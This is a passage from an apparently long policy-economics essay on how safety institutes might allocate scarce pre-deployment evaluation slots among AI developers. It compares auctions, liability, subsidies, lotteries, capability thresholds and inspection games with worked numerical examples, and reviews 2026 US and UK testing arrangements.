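A could also profit by spying on B. If A learned B's report in advance, it could claim a serious flaw only when B was about to agree, and would earn 0.83 on average. Spying would be worth 0.28 to A, almost three times as much as studying the flaw. In *First Best Implementation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Larionov, Pham and colleagues (2022) note a similar weakness in the Crémer-McLean mechanism, which may give participants a strong incentive to learn about one another.

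Larionov and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't use bets. It needs at least four participants, each of whom receives a piece of information that is useless by itself, but any two pieces together reveal the truth. Suppose the state is 1 if a flaw is minor and 2 if it is serious, and a secret number from 1 to 5 is drawn at random. Developer i learns only the remainder when the state plus i times the secret number is divided by 5 (with 5 in place of 0). If the state is 1 and the secret number is 2, the four developers learn 3, 5, 2 and 4.

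Each of these numbers is as likely when the flaw is minor as when it is serious. But anyone who sees the first two can subtract 3 from 5 to get the secret number, then subtract 2 from 3 to get the state. If one developer lies, the other three reports are still consistent with each other, so the evaluator can identify the liar and ignore its report. No developer can then change the outcome on its own, and the evaluator can carry out any decision it would make if it knew the truth.

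With three participants, the evaluator can tell that someone has lied but not who. For example, if the reports are 2, 5 and 4, the second developer may be lying about a minor flaw or the first about a serious one. The evaluator would need a penalty severe enough to punish all three. Even with four participants, the mechanism protects only against developers who act alone.

Its most questionable assumption is that information costs nothing if it reveals nothing by itself. Larionov and colleagues defend this with the example of companies that buy data from competing suppliers at prices that depend on how informative the data are. They acknowledge that other assumptions may be more reasonable in some cases, and red-teaming seems to be such a case. Somebody has to attack the model to discover the flaw, and dividing the results into four pieces that reveal nothing by themselves doesn't make the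 attack any cheaper.

### Payments after the results are known

An evaluator can wait to see the effects of an allocation instead of predicting them. In *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2004) proposed a two-stage mechanism. Participants first report their information, and the designer chooses the allocation. Participants then observe and report what the allocation was worth to them, and the designer makes the final payments. According to Kunimoto and Zhang (2019), truthful reporting in both stages is an equilibrium, the allocation is efficient, and the payments always balance, so the designer needs no outside money.

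The second stage lets the designer pay each participant what the others actually gained, minus a charge that the participant can't influence. In the earlier example with types of 0.8 and 0.6 and α = 0.5, the slot was worth 1.1 to A and 1.0 to B. If B gets it, B later reports a gain of 1.0 and the evaluator pays A that amount. If A gets it, A gains 1.1. Moving the slot from B to A is therefore worth 0.1 to A, the same as to society. Under the generalized VCG mechanism, the same move was worth 0.2 to A.

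These payments remove the baseline's excess incentive to investigate. At α = 0.5, the second investigation would be worth only 0.042 to the developer, so developers would stop after one, as a planner would. The payments also correct a case of too little investigation. Without them, developer C gained nothing from testing its idea for an attack that could decide whether A or B should get the slot. With payments that depend on the others' realised gains, C would receive the full 0.15 that its investigation adds.

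A developer's second report affects only what others pay or receive, so the developer has no reason either to lie about its gains or to report them accurately. Two developers could also agree to exaggerate each other's gains.

A harder problem for evaluations is that their benefits mostly can't be observed. Li mentions that the winner of an American offshore oil lease pays the government a share of the revenue, which both sides can measure. The main benefit of a successful safety test, by contrast, is the harm it prevents. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw before release will never know how much harm the flaw would have done, so it can't report a realised gain even if it wants to.

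The practical way to apply the same idea is to charge developers for harm that does happen, since it is easier to observe. A developer might post a bond before release and forfeit it if its model causes damage, or a court might make it pay afterwards. Such a charge addresses harm to the public, which an auction among developers leaves out.

Suppose again that a test of developer i's model is worth θᵢ to the developer and spares outsiders a loss of hθᵢ. If developers must pay for such losses, the test is worth (1 + h)θᵢ to developer i, and all developers bid accordingly. A finding that moves the slot from a rival with type y to developer i is then worth (1 + h)(θᵢ − y) both to developer i and to society. With h = 1, the fifth investigation in the baseline is worth 0.054 to its developer instead of 0.027, so all five developers investigate, as a planner would want. The evaluator doesn't need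 to know h or any developer's type, because the charge depends only on the damage.

However, the charge has to cover most of the harm. With h = 1, a fourth developer investigates once the expected charge reaches about 23 per cent of the expected harm, but the fifth investigates only at 85 per cent. If courts trace half of all damage to the responsible model, they can in principle compensate by doubling the charge in those cases.

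Doubling doesn't help with a catastrophe, because no developer can pay for one. Suppose an untested model has one chance in a hundred of causing damage of 100, so the expected harm is 1. If the developer has 5 to lose, its expected payment is at most 0.05, or 5 per cent of the expected harm, whatever a court orders. In the baseline, that much liability is too little to persuade even a fourth developer to investigate. A bond guarantees payment, but it can't exceed what the developer can deposit, and it ties up the money. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a bond of 5 held for two years costs 1.0, which is the most the slot could be worth to a developer in the private-value baseline. Requiring insurance would make more money available, but the insurer would have to judge the model's risk to set a fair premium.

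Some harm also never leads to a charge because nobody can trace it. An attacker might use three different models to plan an intrusion, or the damage might appear years later, when the developer no longer exists. Liability therefore works best for frequent, moderate and traceable harm, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's data, and worst for the catastrophic risks that outside evaluators spend much of their time on.

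The legal rule also affects whether developers investigate. Under a rule that punishes only carelessness, what a developer knew may decide whether it pays at all, so it may avoid investigating if a record of what it knew can be used against it. A charge that depends only on the damage removes this reason to avoid investigating, because the developer pays the same amount whether or not it knew of the danger.

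### Paying for investigation directly

Under all the remedies so far, the evaluator cannot see how much developers investigate. The problem would be much simpler if it could, as recent work on financial markets illustrates. *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) studies traders who pay for information and then submit offers to buy or sell at different prices. Because the traders rely on common sources, their information contains some of the same errors. Taxes and subsidies can make them use a given amount of information efficiently, but the same policies lead them to acquire the wrong amount. In almost all cases, no policy based only on prices and each trader's own volume can correct both the use and the acquisition of information.

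Pavan and colleagues find two ways to correct traders' incentive to gather information. If the authorities can verify what traders spend on information, they can tax or subsidize that spending separately. Otherwise, they can make each trader's tax depend on the total volume of trade. The second method probably doesn't carry over to evaluation slots, because their market has so many traders that none can affect the total, whereas each of five developers could.

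The first method is easy to apply in the baseline. At α = 0.5, a tax of 0.05 on each investigation would leave only one developer investigating, since the first investigation is worth 0.125 to its developer and the second 0.083. With private values and h = 1, a subsidy of 0.025 per investigation would make all five developers investigate. This would cost the evaluator 0.125 in total, but most of that is a transfer to developers. The two extra investigations would raise total value by 0.035 after their costs.

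A subsidy for investigation can reward only what the evaluator sees. The evaluator might see invoices, computing records or staff hours, but these don't show how hard the team tried to break the model. If a developer can collect the subsidy for a month of easy benchmarks, it will be tempted to run those. If investigation were taxed instead, developers would call their red-teaming something else to avoid paying. Such a tax would also be a strange policy for a safety institute, and it makes sense only if findings serve no purpose other than winning slots.

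Subsidizing a shared test is more promising. In the earlier example, where five developers might each leave the search for a flaw to the others, the evaluator could test the shared model and tell everyone the result. A fee of 0.01 from each developer, less than any of them gains from the warning, would cover the test's cost of 0.05.

The evaluator needs to know which risks the products share, and a shared test misses flaws that a developer's own modifications introduced. The test also takes time from the experts who carry out the other evaluations. That time is worthwhile if one test informs decisions about five products, but less so if the developers have changed the model so much that the result applies to only one or two.

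Regulators could instead require every developer to run a minimum set of tests. In the baseline, requiring all five developers to investigate is wasteful with private values and no harm to outsiders, but right with h = 1. A minimum therefore makes more sense for risks to the public than for risks that mostly hurt the developer or its customers. The requirement covers only tests that a regulator can describe in advance.

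### Charging for access to information

Sometimes a developer can't investigate properly without the evaluator's help. It may need classified information about how attackers work, a secure facility, or a test suite that the evaluator keeps secret so that developers can't train their models on it. The evaluator can then control who investigates by choosing who gets access.

Several auction models give the seller this kind of control. In Crémer, Spiegel and Zheng's *Auctions with costly information acquisition* (2009), bidders must pay to learn their values, and the seller decides in each period whom to invite, depending on earlier bids. The seller can use these invitations to collect the whole surplus. Li notes that the mechanism is also ex ante efficient but relies on the seller's control over access to information. *Efficient and Optimal Mechanisms with Private Information* finds that when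 bidders' costs of learning their values differ and are private, the seller should admit those with the lowest costs first and then allocate the object efficiently among them.

*Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) combines a VCG mechanism with a schedule of fees charged before the auction. Its bidders have independent private values, so the VCG mechanism already gives them the right incentive to investigate, and the fees only determine how much of the gain goes to the seller. When values are linked, a fee could also limit the number of investigations. In the baseline at α = 0.5, any access fee between about 0.033 and 0.075 would leave exactly one developer willing to pay.

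Charging for access is a risky way for a safety evaluator to save money. Developers that can't get access can't use the findings to repair their models, and the public loses any protection those repairs would have provided. If outsiders bear at least as much of the harm as the developer does, as seems likely for biological and cyber risks, the evaluator should usually make access cheaper. Fees are easier to defend when the facility is full and the evaluator has to turn someone away anyway.

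Liability and subsidies seem the most useful of these remedies for AI, because the argument that developers investigate too little rests mainly on harm to the public. Coarse rules require less information about individual developers than most of the alternatives, but they correct too much investigation, which is the less likely error.

| Remedy | Error it corrects | Information the evaluator needs |
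|---|---|---|
| A few permitted bids, or limits on who may bid | Too much investigation of linked risks | How strongly values are linked, and how much developers learn from extra spending |
| Payments that compare reports | Too much or too little | How likely each developer is to make each report in each state |
| Splitting information among four or more developers | Too much or too little | How the pieces fit together, and that no developers are colluding |
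| Payments based on realised gains | Too much or too little, as far as developers' own gains are concerned | What the slot turned out to be worth to whoever received it |
| Bonds or liability | Too little, because of harm to the public | How much harm occurred, which model caused it, and whether the developer can pay |
| A tax or subsidy on investigation | Too much (tax) or too little (subsidy) | What each developer really spent on investigation, and how far its gain differs from society's |
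| Shared testing | Too little, because developers wait for one another | Which risks the products have in common |
| Required minimum tests | Too little | Which tests are worth their cost for every developer |
| Fees or limits on access to information | Too much | Developers' costs, and that they can't investigate without the evaluator |

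## How access is allocated without prices

As of late 2026, no government institute auctions its evaluation slots. Three things determine which models outsiders test: agreements between institutes and developers, a capability threshold, and developers' choice of evaluator. Knowing how risky its model is does not improve a developer's chance of getting a slot under any of these.

### Who gets tested now

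In the United States, access starts with an agreement between a developer and the government. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier, renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The earlier agreements date from 2024, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If CAISI's 40-odd evaluations all came after them, it averaged roughly two a month. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements.

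The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, less than IFP estimated, has no permanent director and no longer regularly publishes its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Without published research, outsiders cannot check whether the centre tests the models that most need testing.

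Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a capability threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any licensing requirement.

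A draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The longest period in the American order is 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is about as long as the shortest period that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

Officials finished a framework for carrying out the order by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

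The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, assess the standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear what resources the benchmarking will get.

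Neither the order nor CAISI's announcement includes a rule for who goes first when developers submit more models than the government can test. The unpublished framework may have one. Without such a rule, testing probably follows developers' release dates, which amounts to first come, first served.

Britain's AISI depends even more visibly on what developers choose to submit. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. One institute can therefore have spare experts while another, with better access to models, has too few.

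Developers also pick independent evaluators themselves. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 520 working days of expert time, more than twice as much as the ten-person, twenty-day evaluation in the earlier cost estimate. The first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so the arrangement isn't simply a longer pre-deployment test. But Apollo's six people can't test another developer's model during those months.

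Demand for such people is likely to rise. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they all recruit from the same small pool at once, the auditors' time will go to the companies that sign them first or offer the best terms, whether or not those companies have the riskiest models.

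### How unequal access is

Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get before a release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Evaluators with no access before release have to test the commercial version, where safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

The length of access determines how many models a team can test. In a year of 240 working days, one team could do 48 five-day evaluations or 12 20-day evaluations. A count such as CAISI's 40 is therefore a poor measure of how much scrutiny each model received. Deeper access can save some time, because evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers need fewer samples to measure its abilities precisely.

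Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to how much a model's capabilities have changed. Evaluators might only send prompts to a minor update, while a step-change in capabilities would justify full access to the model's internal workings. This would ration experts' time by capability even if every model got some test. Someone would also have to judge the size of the change before the evaluation starts.

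The best-known figures on unequal access concern performance rather than safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They reported that a few developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that private testing was open to all developers.

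Testing many versions raises the published score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions receive scores that differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above their true quality. A developer with many safety evaluations could likewise choose its most reassuring result, unless the evaluator publishes all of them. The study does not show that this happens with safety tests, which are repeated far less often.

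### First come, first served

When the first applicant gets the slot, the result depends on whether developers can do anything to apply earlier. If they can't, the order in which models are ready is unrelated to their risk. In the baseline with five developers, private values and an investigation cost of 0.05, the slot is then worth 0.5 on average, the same as when nobody investigates.

Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by investigating its model's risk, and may lose its place in the queue if it spends two weeks on red-teaming. It has no reason to lie about the risk, but it has a reason to claim that the model is ready before it is, and evaluators may then spend their time on an unfinished version.

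If developers can get ahead by spending more, the queue turns into a race. They might pay engineers to work nights or prepare applications for models they may never release. The developer that values the slot most will spend the most and get it, as in an auction. As we saw, mechanisms with the same allocation give developers the same expected payoffs, up to a constant. The reward for investigating is therefore the same as in an auction, and three of the five developers investigate.

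Unlike in the auction, nobody receives what the developers spend. The slot is worth 0.766 on average, but the race uses up 0.594, the same amount the evaluator would have collected as a fee, and the investigations cost another 0.15. That leaves 0.022, compared with 0.5 if the evaluator had drawn lots.

Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, and Condorelli (2012), in *What Money Can't Buy*, analyse when a contest is better than a lottery despite the effort it wastes. The answer depends on the hazard rate, which is the rate at which types fall just above x among developers whose types are at least x. If this rate rises with x, as it does when types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest types are close together, so competition between them wastes more than the better allocation is worth, and a lottery is best. If the rate falls as x rises,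 a few types are far above the rest, and a contest is better. For other distributions, the best rule may use effort to separate developers into broad groups and a lottery to choose within a group.

A contest can produce more value than a lottery. Suppose five developers want the slot, and each has a 10 per cent chance of valuing it at 10 and otherwise values it at 0.1. Suppose also that developers already know their own values. On average, a lottery yields 1.09, while a contest yields 4.15 but uses up 0.91 in competition, which leaves 3.25. A developer with a routine update won't spend more than 0.1 on getting ahead, so one with a great deal at stake can usually outdo the others by spending little.

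Harm to the public also favours racing over a lottery, because racing wastes only the developers' resources, while a better choice of which model to test protects outsiders as well. In the baseline, racing does better than a lottery when a test prevents more than 1.8 times as much loss to outsiders as to the developer, again assuming that the developers with the most to gain have the most dangerous models.

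An evaluator could try to make developers' effort useful, for instance by giving slots to those with the most thorough safety documentation. But in the baseline, such a contest beats a lottery only if more than four-fifths of what developers spend on it produces something of equal value, and much of the paperwork that wins a contest may serve no other purpose.

### Lotteries

A lottery gives a model with a type of 0.9 the same chance of getting the slot as one with a type of 0.1. Nothing a developer learns or says changes that chance, so it neither investigates nor lies to get the slot. In the baseline, the lottery forgoes the second-price auction's net gain of 0.116. However, the lottery is the better rule when a shared flaw strongly links the developers' values.

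Developers can still cheat by entering more than once. If four rivals each enter one model and a developer enters three versions of its own, its chance of winning rises from 1 in 5 to 3 in 7. If all five do this, the chances are equal again, but the evaluator has fifteen applications to sort through. A limit of one entry per developer prevents this, but it also treats a company with three distinct products like a company with one.

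The timing of the draw matters when taking part has a cost. Suppose an evaluation costs the developer 0.4 in staff time and delay, leaving an average gain of 0.1 from entering a model it hasn't investigated. Learning the model's type would raise the average gain to 0.18, because the developer could decline when the test isn't worthwhile, but investigating costs 0.05. Before the draw, the extra 0.08 matters only if the developer wins, so with five entrants it is worth 0.016, too little to justify investigating. A developer that has already won would gain the full 0.08 and would therefore investigate. An evaluator that draws early and lets winners pass their slots to others can get some of the benefit of investigation without payments.

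That benefit depends on developers' own interests, because a developer will decline a test that is worth too little to it, even if the public would gain a great deal. An evaluator that wants random selection to work as an inspection would have to forbid winners from declining.

### Capability thresholds

A threshold rule limits the slot to models above a certain level of capability. If several qualify, the evaluator draws lots among them, and if none does, it can draw lots among all the models. In the baseline, if the evaluator can measure every type accurately, a threshold of t gives the slot an average value of

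(1 + t)/2 − t⁵/2.

The best threshold is about 0.669, which gives an average value of 0.767. Before costs, this matches the second-price auction with three investigators. The threshold works well because the evaluator can avoid most of the loss from choosing at random without finding the riskiest model.

Setting the threshold at the wrong level lowers the slot's average value. At 0.2, nearly every model qualifies and the average is 0.60. At 0.9, the average is 0.655, because in 59 per cent of cases no model qualifies and the choice is random. The right level also rises as models improve. If every type increased by 0.3, an average of about 3.2 of the five models would exceed the old threshold of 0.669, instead of 1.7, and the draw among them would be less selective.

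Screening models uses some of the same expert time as evaluating them. If screening reduced the net value by 0.05 per model, the net value would fall from 0.767 to 0.517, hardly better than a lottery. An automated benchmark may use far fewer resources, which is a good argument for the one in Executive Order 14409. However, the order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but not break into networks would not qualify, even if testing it would be very valuable.

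When the evaluator does the measuring, a developer has no reason to investigate its model to win the slot, because its findings aren't used. But it can influence the result through the version it submits. A developer that wants the slot could submit a version tuned to do well on cyber tasks, and one that doesn't could submit an unfinished version or not request the slot. Keeping the benchmark secret makes such tuning harder, but it also leaves developers unsure which of their models will qualify. A developer could narrow down the threshold by asking about a series of increasingly capable versions.

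If the evaluator instead takes developers' word for whether a model qualifies, every developer that wants the slot will say that its model does. The threshold will then exclude none of them, and the evaluator will in effect assign the slot by lottery.

### Priority by reported risk

Giving the slot to the developer that reports the highest risk fails if reports cost nothing and nobody checks them. Suppose that, in the baseline, four developers have investigated and report truthfully. If the fifth does the same, it receives 0.167 on average, minus the 0.05 it spent investigating. If it skips the investigation and claims the maximum risk, it receives 0.5. All five have this incentive, so they all claim the maximum, nobody investigates and the evaluator has to draw lots.

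In practice, reporting danger may have consequences beyond the evaluation slot. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that fears the same treatment has a reason to play down its model's risk. This fear could deter false claims of danger, as the burden of racing does. But it is likely to be strongest among developers with the most dangerous models, which are the ones the evaluator wants to hear from.

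The rule works much better when developers must prove what they report. A developer can then show its true findings or stay silent, but can't fake them. The evaluator gives the slot to the developer that proves the highest risk above 0.5, or draws lots among all five if none does. In the baseline, the first investigation is then worth 0.300 to the developer that makes it and the fifth is worth 0.159, compared with 0.125 and 0.027 under the second-price auction.

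All five developers therefore investigate, although a planner would have only three do so. The slot's average value rises to 0.828, but subtracting 0.25 in investigation costs leaves 0.578, compared with 0.616 in the auction. Developers investigate too much because a winner takes the slot from a rival without paying for the rival's loss. If each investigation cost 0.15, all five would still investigate, and the net value would fall to 0.078.

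This excess investigation becomes useful when the harm to outsiders is large enough. If a test protects the public as much as it protects the developer, a planner wants all five developers to investigate. With the public's protection counted, priority by proven risk yields a net value of 1.406, close to the best possible 1.417, while the auction yields 1.381 because only three developers investigate. A rule without payments can therefore do better than an auction that doesn't account for the public's protection. However, when there is no harm to outsiders and a shared flaw links the developers' values at α = 0.5, the five investigations leave everyone 0.086 worse off in total than a lottery would.

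Proof of a model's risk is hard to obtain, since a team can make the model look more dangerous by testing it without safeguards that the public version will have. A developer may also delay fixing a flaw because it would lose its slot without it. An evaluator could reduce these delays by counting risks the developer has already found and fixed when it allocates slots, then using the slot to test whether the fix works. It would still need a way to check developers' reports at a reasonable cost.

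The net values in the table are for the baseline case, which has private values and no harm to outsiders. The table includes the second-price auction for comparison.

| Rule | Who gets the slot | What a developer gains by investigating | How it can gain by misreporting | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, without a race | Whoever is ready first | Nothing | Claiming to be ready too early | 0.500 |
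| First come, with a race | The highest type | The same as in the auction | Not at all, if only real effort counts | 0.022 |
| Lottery | Anyone | Nothing | Entering several versions | 0.500 |
| Threshold that the evaluator measures | Anyone above the threshold | Nothing | Submitting an unrepresentative version | Up to 0.767, minus the cost of measuring |
| Priority by unproven reports | Anyone | Nothing | Claiming the maximum risk | 0.500 |
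| Priority by proven risk | The highest proven type | 0.159 to 0.300 | Exaggerating risk in tests | 0.578 |
| Second-price auction | The highest type | 0.027 to 0.125 | Not at all | 0.616 |

### Drug-review vouchers as a comparison

American drug regulation gives some drugs faster review at no extra charge, and also lets companies buy faster review from one another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, but within six if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing treatment. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected tropical diseases can also earn a priority review voucher. Congress later extended the vouchers to drugs for rare childhood diseases and for threats such as biological weapons. A company can use its voucher to get a six-month review for another drug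 that would not otherwise qualify, or sell the voucher to another company.

The first voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014. A year later, the drug company AbbVie paid $350 million for one, and prices then fell to around $100 million for several years as more vouchers came on the market. Since a voucher saves about four months, buyers paid roughly $17 million to $88 million for each month of earlier review. No comparable figure exists for what AI developers would pay to be evaluated sooner.

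The evidence on whether vouchers lead companies to develop the intended drugs is weak. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Drug Development*, found that the few existing studies detected little or no effect. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, though only one called them pivotal. Companies that can earn vouchers have an interest in reporting such influence. Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases*, found no increase in the number of drugs entering clinical trials, but found that drugs moved faster from the first phase of trials to the second.

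An AI evaluator could give a voucher for an early slot to any developer that discloses a serious flaw in a shared model. This would give developers a reason to search for such flaws instead of waiting for others to find them. The finder could sell the voucher, so it would use the slot only if the slot was worth more to it than the sale price. Most of the money from a sale would go to the developer that found the flaw instead of to the evaluator.

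A priority review voucher moves FDA resources towards the drug whose owner will pay most for speed. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office that vouchers made it harder to set priorities by public health, because staff had to hurry through reviews of less important drugs. The problem would be worse for an AI evaluator with one biology team, since a voucher holder's harmless model could displace a dangerous model. AI evaluations, unlike most drug reviews, also have to fit into a short period before release, so a displaced model may not be tested at all.

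A voucher market would have few buyers and sellers because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one rich company could buy every voucher to keep its rivals waiting. Judging what deserves a voucher would also be harder than it is for the FDA, which awards one when it approves a drug after years of trials. An AI evaluator would have to decide how serious a newly reported flaw is and whether the finder was the first to discover it.

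The largest difference is that a drug company can't legally sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, while an AI developer in the United States or Britain can release a model without any outside evaluation. Four months of faster review can therefore mean four more months of sales for a drug company. For an AI developer, a place at the front of the queue is worth only as much as the developer thinks it will gain from being tested.

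## When developers would rather not be evaluated

In the auction models, every developer wants a slot, but a real developer may prefer not to be evaluated. An evaluation can delay a release and show outsiders how a company built its model. It can also create a record that the company knew of a danger, which gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Kelly reported that Anthropic declined twice in one month to submit a model to Britain's AISI.

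When developers can refuse evaluation, an evaluator may see only the safest models. Suppose a developer gains 0.3 in credibility if its model passes an evaluation and loses 1 if it fails, and that models' chances of failing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It gains from volunteering only if its model's chance of failing is below about 23 per cent. A developer that hasn't investigated expects to fail half the time, so it doesn't volunteer. Even if slots were free and plentiful, finding out whether to volunteer would be worth only 0.035 on average, less than the 0.05 that an investigation costs in the baseline, so no developer investigates or volunteers. If some developers already know their chances, an auction gives the slot to the one least likely to fail.

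An evaluator that wants to test the other models has to choose them itself, and its problem becomes one of targeting inspections.

### An inspection game

A developer can spend $2 million on its own safety work or skip it. If an evaluator inspects the developer and finds the work missing, the developer loses $10 million, through a fine or a blocked release. It skips the work if

saving > chance of inspection × penalty.

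The inspection rate needed to deter a developer from skipping the work is therefore the saving divided by the penalty, or 20 per cent, assuming that a developer does the work when it is indifferent between doing and skipping it. If inspectors notice missing work only half the time, the rate has to be 40 per cent. If they notice it one time in six, even inspecting every time is not enough.

The evaluator also has to keep inspecting when it expects to find nothing. Suppose an inspection costs $280,000, as in the earlier estimate, and catching a negligent developer prevents $14 million of harm. An evaluator that decides case by case won't inspect a developer it believes has done the work. But if it never inspects, the developer will skip the work. In equilibrium, the developer skips it 2 per cent of the time (0.28/14), just often enough to make inspection worthwhile, and the evaluator inspects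 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty would halve the inspection rate, but the developer would still skip the work 2 per cent of the time. If the evaluator can commit in advance to inspecting 20 per cent of the time, the developer won't skip the work at all.

This assumes that the developer can't refuse an inspection. If refusing costs a developer only $1 million in reputation, one that has skipped the work will refuse and lose that amount instead of $10 million. The loss is less than the $2 million it saved by skipping the work, so no inspection rate deters it. Under the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States, the cost of refusing limits what inspections can achieve.

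### Dividing one slot among five developers

Developers differ in what they save by skipping safety work, what they can lose, and how much harm they might do. In this example, amounts are in millions of dollars, and E is a small company that can't pay a penalty above 5.

| Developer | Saving | Penalty | Inspection rate that deters it | Harm if it skips the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 40% | 50 |
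| B | 3 | 10 | 30% | 30 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 20% | 24 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 60% | 30 |

The evaluator can inspect one developer, and an inspection that finds missing safety work prevents the harm. If the evaluator always inspects A, the most dangerous, A does its safety work and the other four skip theirs, which causes 89 of harm. An equal lottery lowers the expected harm only to 88. Each developer has a 20 per cent chance of inspection, which is enough to make C and D do their safety work. A, B and E still skip theirs, and the inspection catches one of them only some of the time.

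A weighted lottery, with chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent for A, B, C and D, deters all four and leaves only the 30 of harm from E. It works because announcing a 40 per cent chance of inspecting A beforehand prevents 50 of harm, as much as actually inspecting A after it has skipped the work. The evaluator should therefore prioritise developers by the harm prevented per unit of inspection probability. This is 125 for A, 120 for C, 100 for B and 50 for both D and E. After A, C and B, only D fits into the remaining 10 per cent of capacity.

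The plan is hard to stick to. Everybody knows that E has skipped its safety work and that the others have done theirs, so the evaluator will be tempted to inspect E. If developers expect it to give in, A, B, C and D will skip their work too, and the harm rises to 109.

The evaluator must also know each developer's saving and penalty. If A actually saves 4.5, a 40 per cent chance of inspection no longer deters it. Inspections would still catch A 40 per cent of the time, but expected harm would rise by 30. Adding a tenth to each inspection rate as a safety margin leaves enough capacity to deter only A, B and C, but leaving D undeterred adds only 5 to expected harm. Higher penalties would help more. If all penalties rose by 60 per cent, one slot could deter all five developers, though E may be unable to pay the higher penalty.

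### What the theory of targeting has established

Two papers from 2026 study commitments of this kind. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying Stackelberg security games to AI. In these games, a defender commits to a way of distributing limited protection, usually a randomized one, and an attacker observes it before picking a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to schedule patrols.

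Kim and colleagues would distribute evaluation reviewers across areas such as coding, medicine and law. Suppose one team can test a model in only one of two areas, and an undetected failure would cause harm of 4 in coding or 12 in medicine. If the team always tests medicine, an attacker exploits coding and causes harm of 4. If it tests each area half the time, the attacker chooses medicine and causes an average harm of 6. The best plan is to test medicine three-quarters of the time and coding one-quarter, which limits the expected harm to 3 whichever area the attacker chooses.

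The paper proves no theorem about AI oversight and tests no allocation. It focuses on which parts of a model to examine, but an institute with few slots must first decide whose model to examine. It also leaves open how to estimate the harm from rare disasters, and an evaluator needs that estimate to calculate the rates. Evaluators can't list the possible failures of a general-purpose model the way an airport can list its terminals.

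Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, do prove results, but about people who claim benefits or credit. Applicants report their circumstances, and an agency commits to auditing each kind of report at a certain rate. If a report brings a payment and an exposed lie brings a penalty, the audit rate that leaves a liar with an expected gain of u is

(payment − u) / penalty.

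An evaluator could apply this to developers' own risk ratings by auditing lower ratings more often. Suppose a lower rating allows an earlier release, so that a rating of high, medium or low is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the developer, and a developer caught lying loses 4. The evaluator would audit half of the low-risk reports, a quarter of the medium-risk reports and none of the high-risk reports. A high-risk developer that lied would then get, on average, no more than the 1 it would get by being honest.

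Das and colleagues also show that audits can fail completely below a certain budget. In this example, if the evaluator can audit no more than one developer in four, every audit policy has an equilibrium in which all the developers report low risk. Small changes near such thresholds have large effects. In one of the paper's own cases, the agency's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.875 as the audit rate for high claims passes 25 per cent, because applicants switch from lying to telling the truth.

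When penalties rise, an evaluator can also lower its audit rates proportionally without weakening deterrence. If penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms, the evaluator gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the reports it receives, so it could publish fixed rates in advance.

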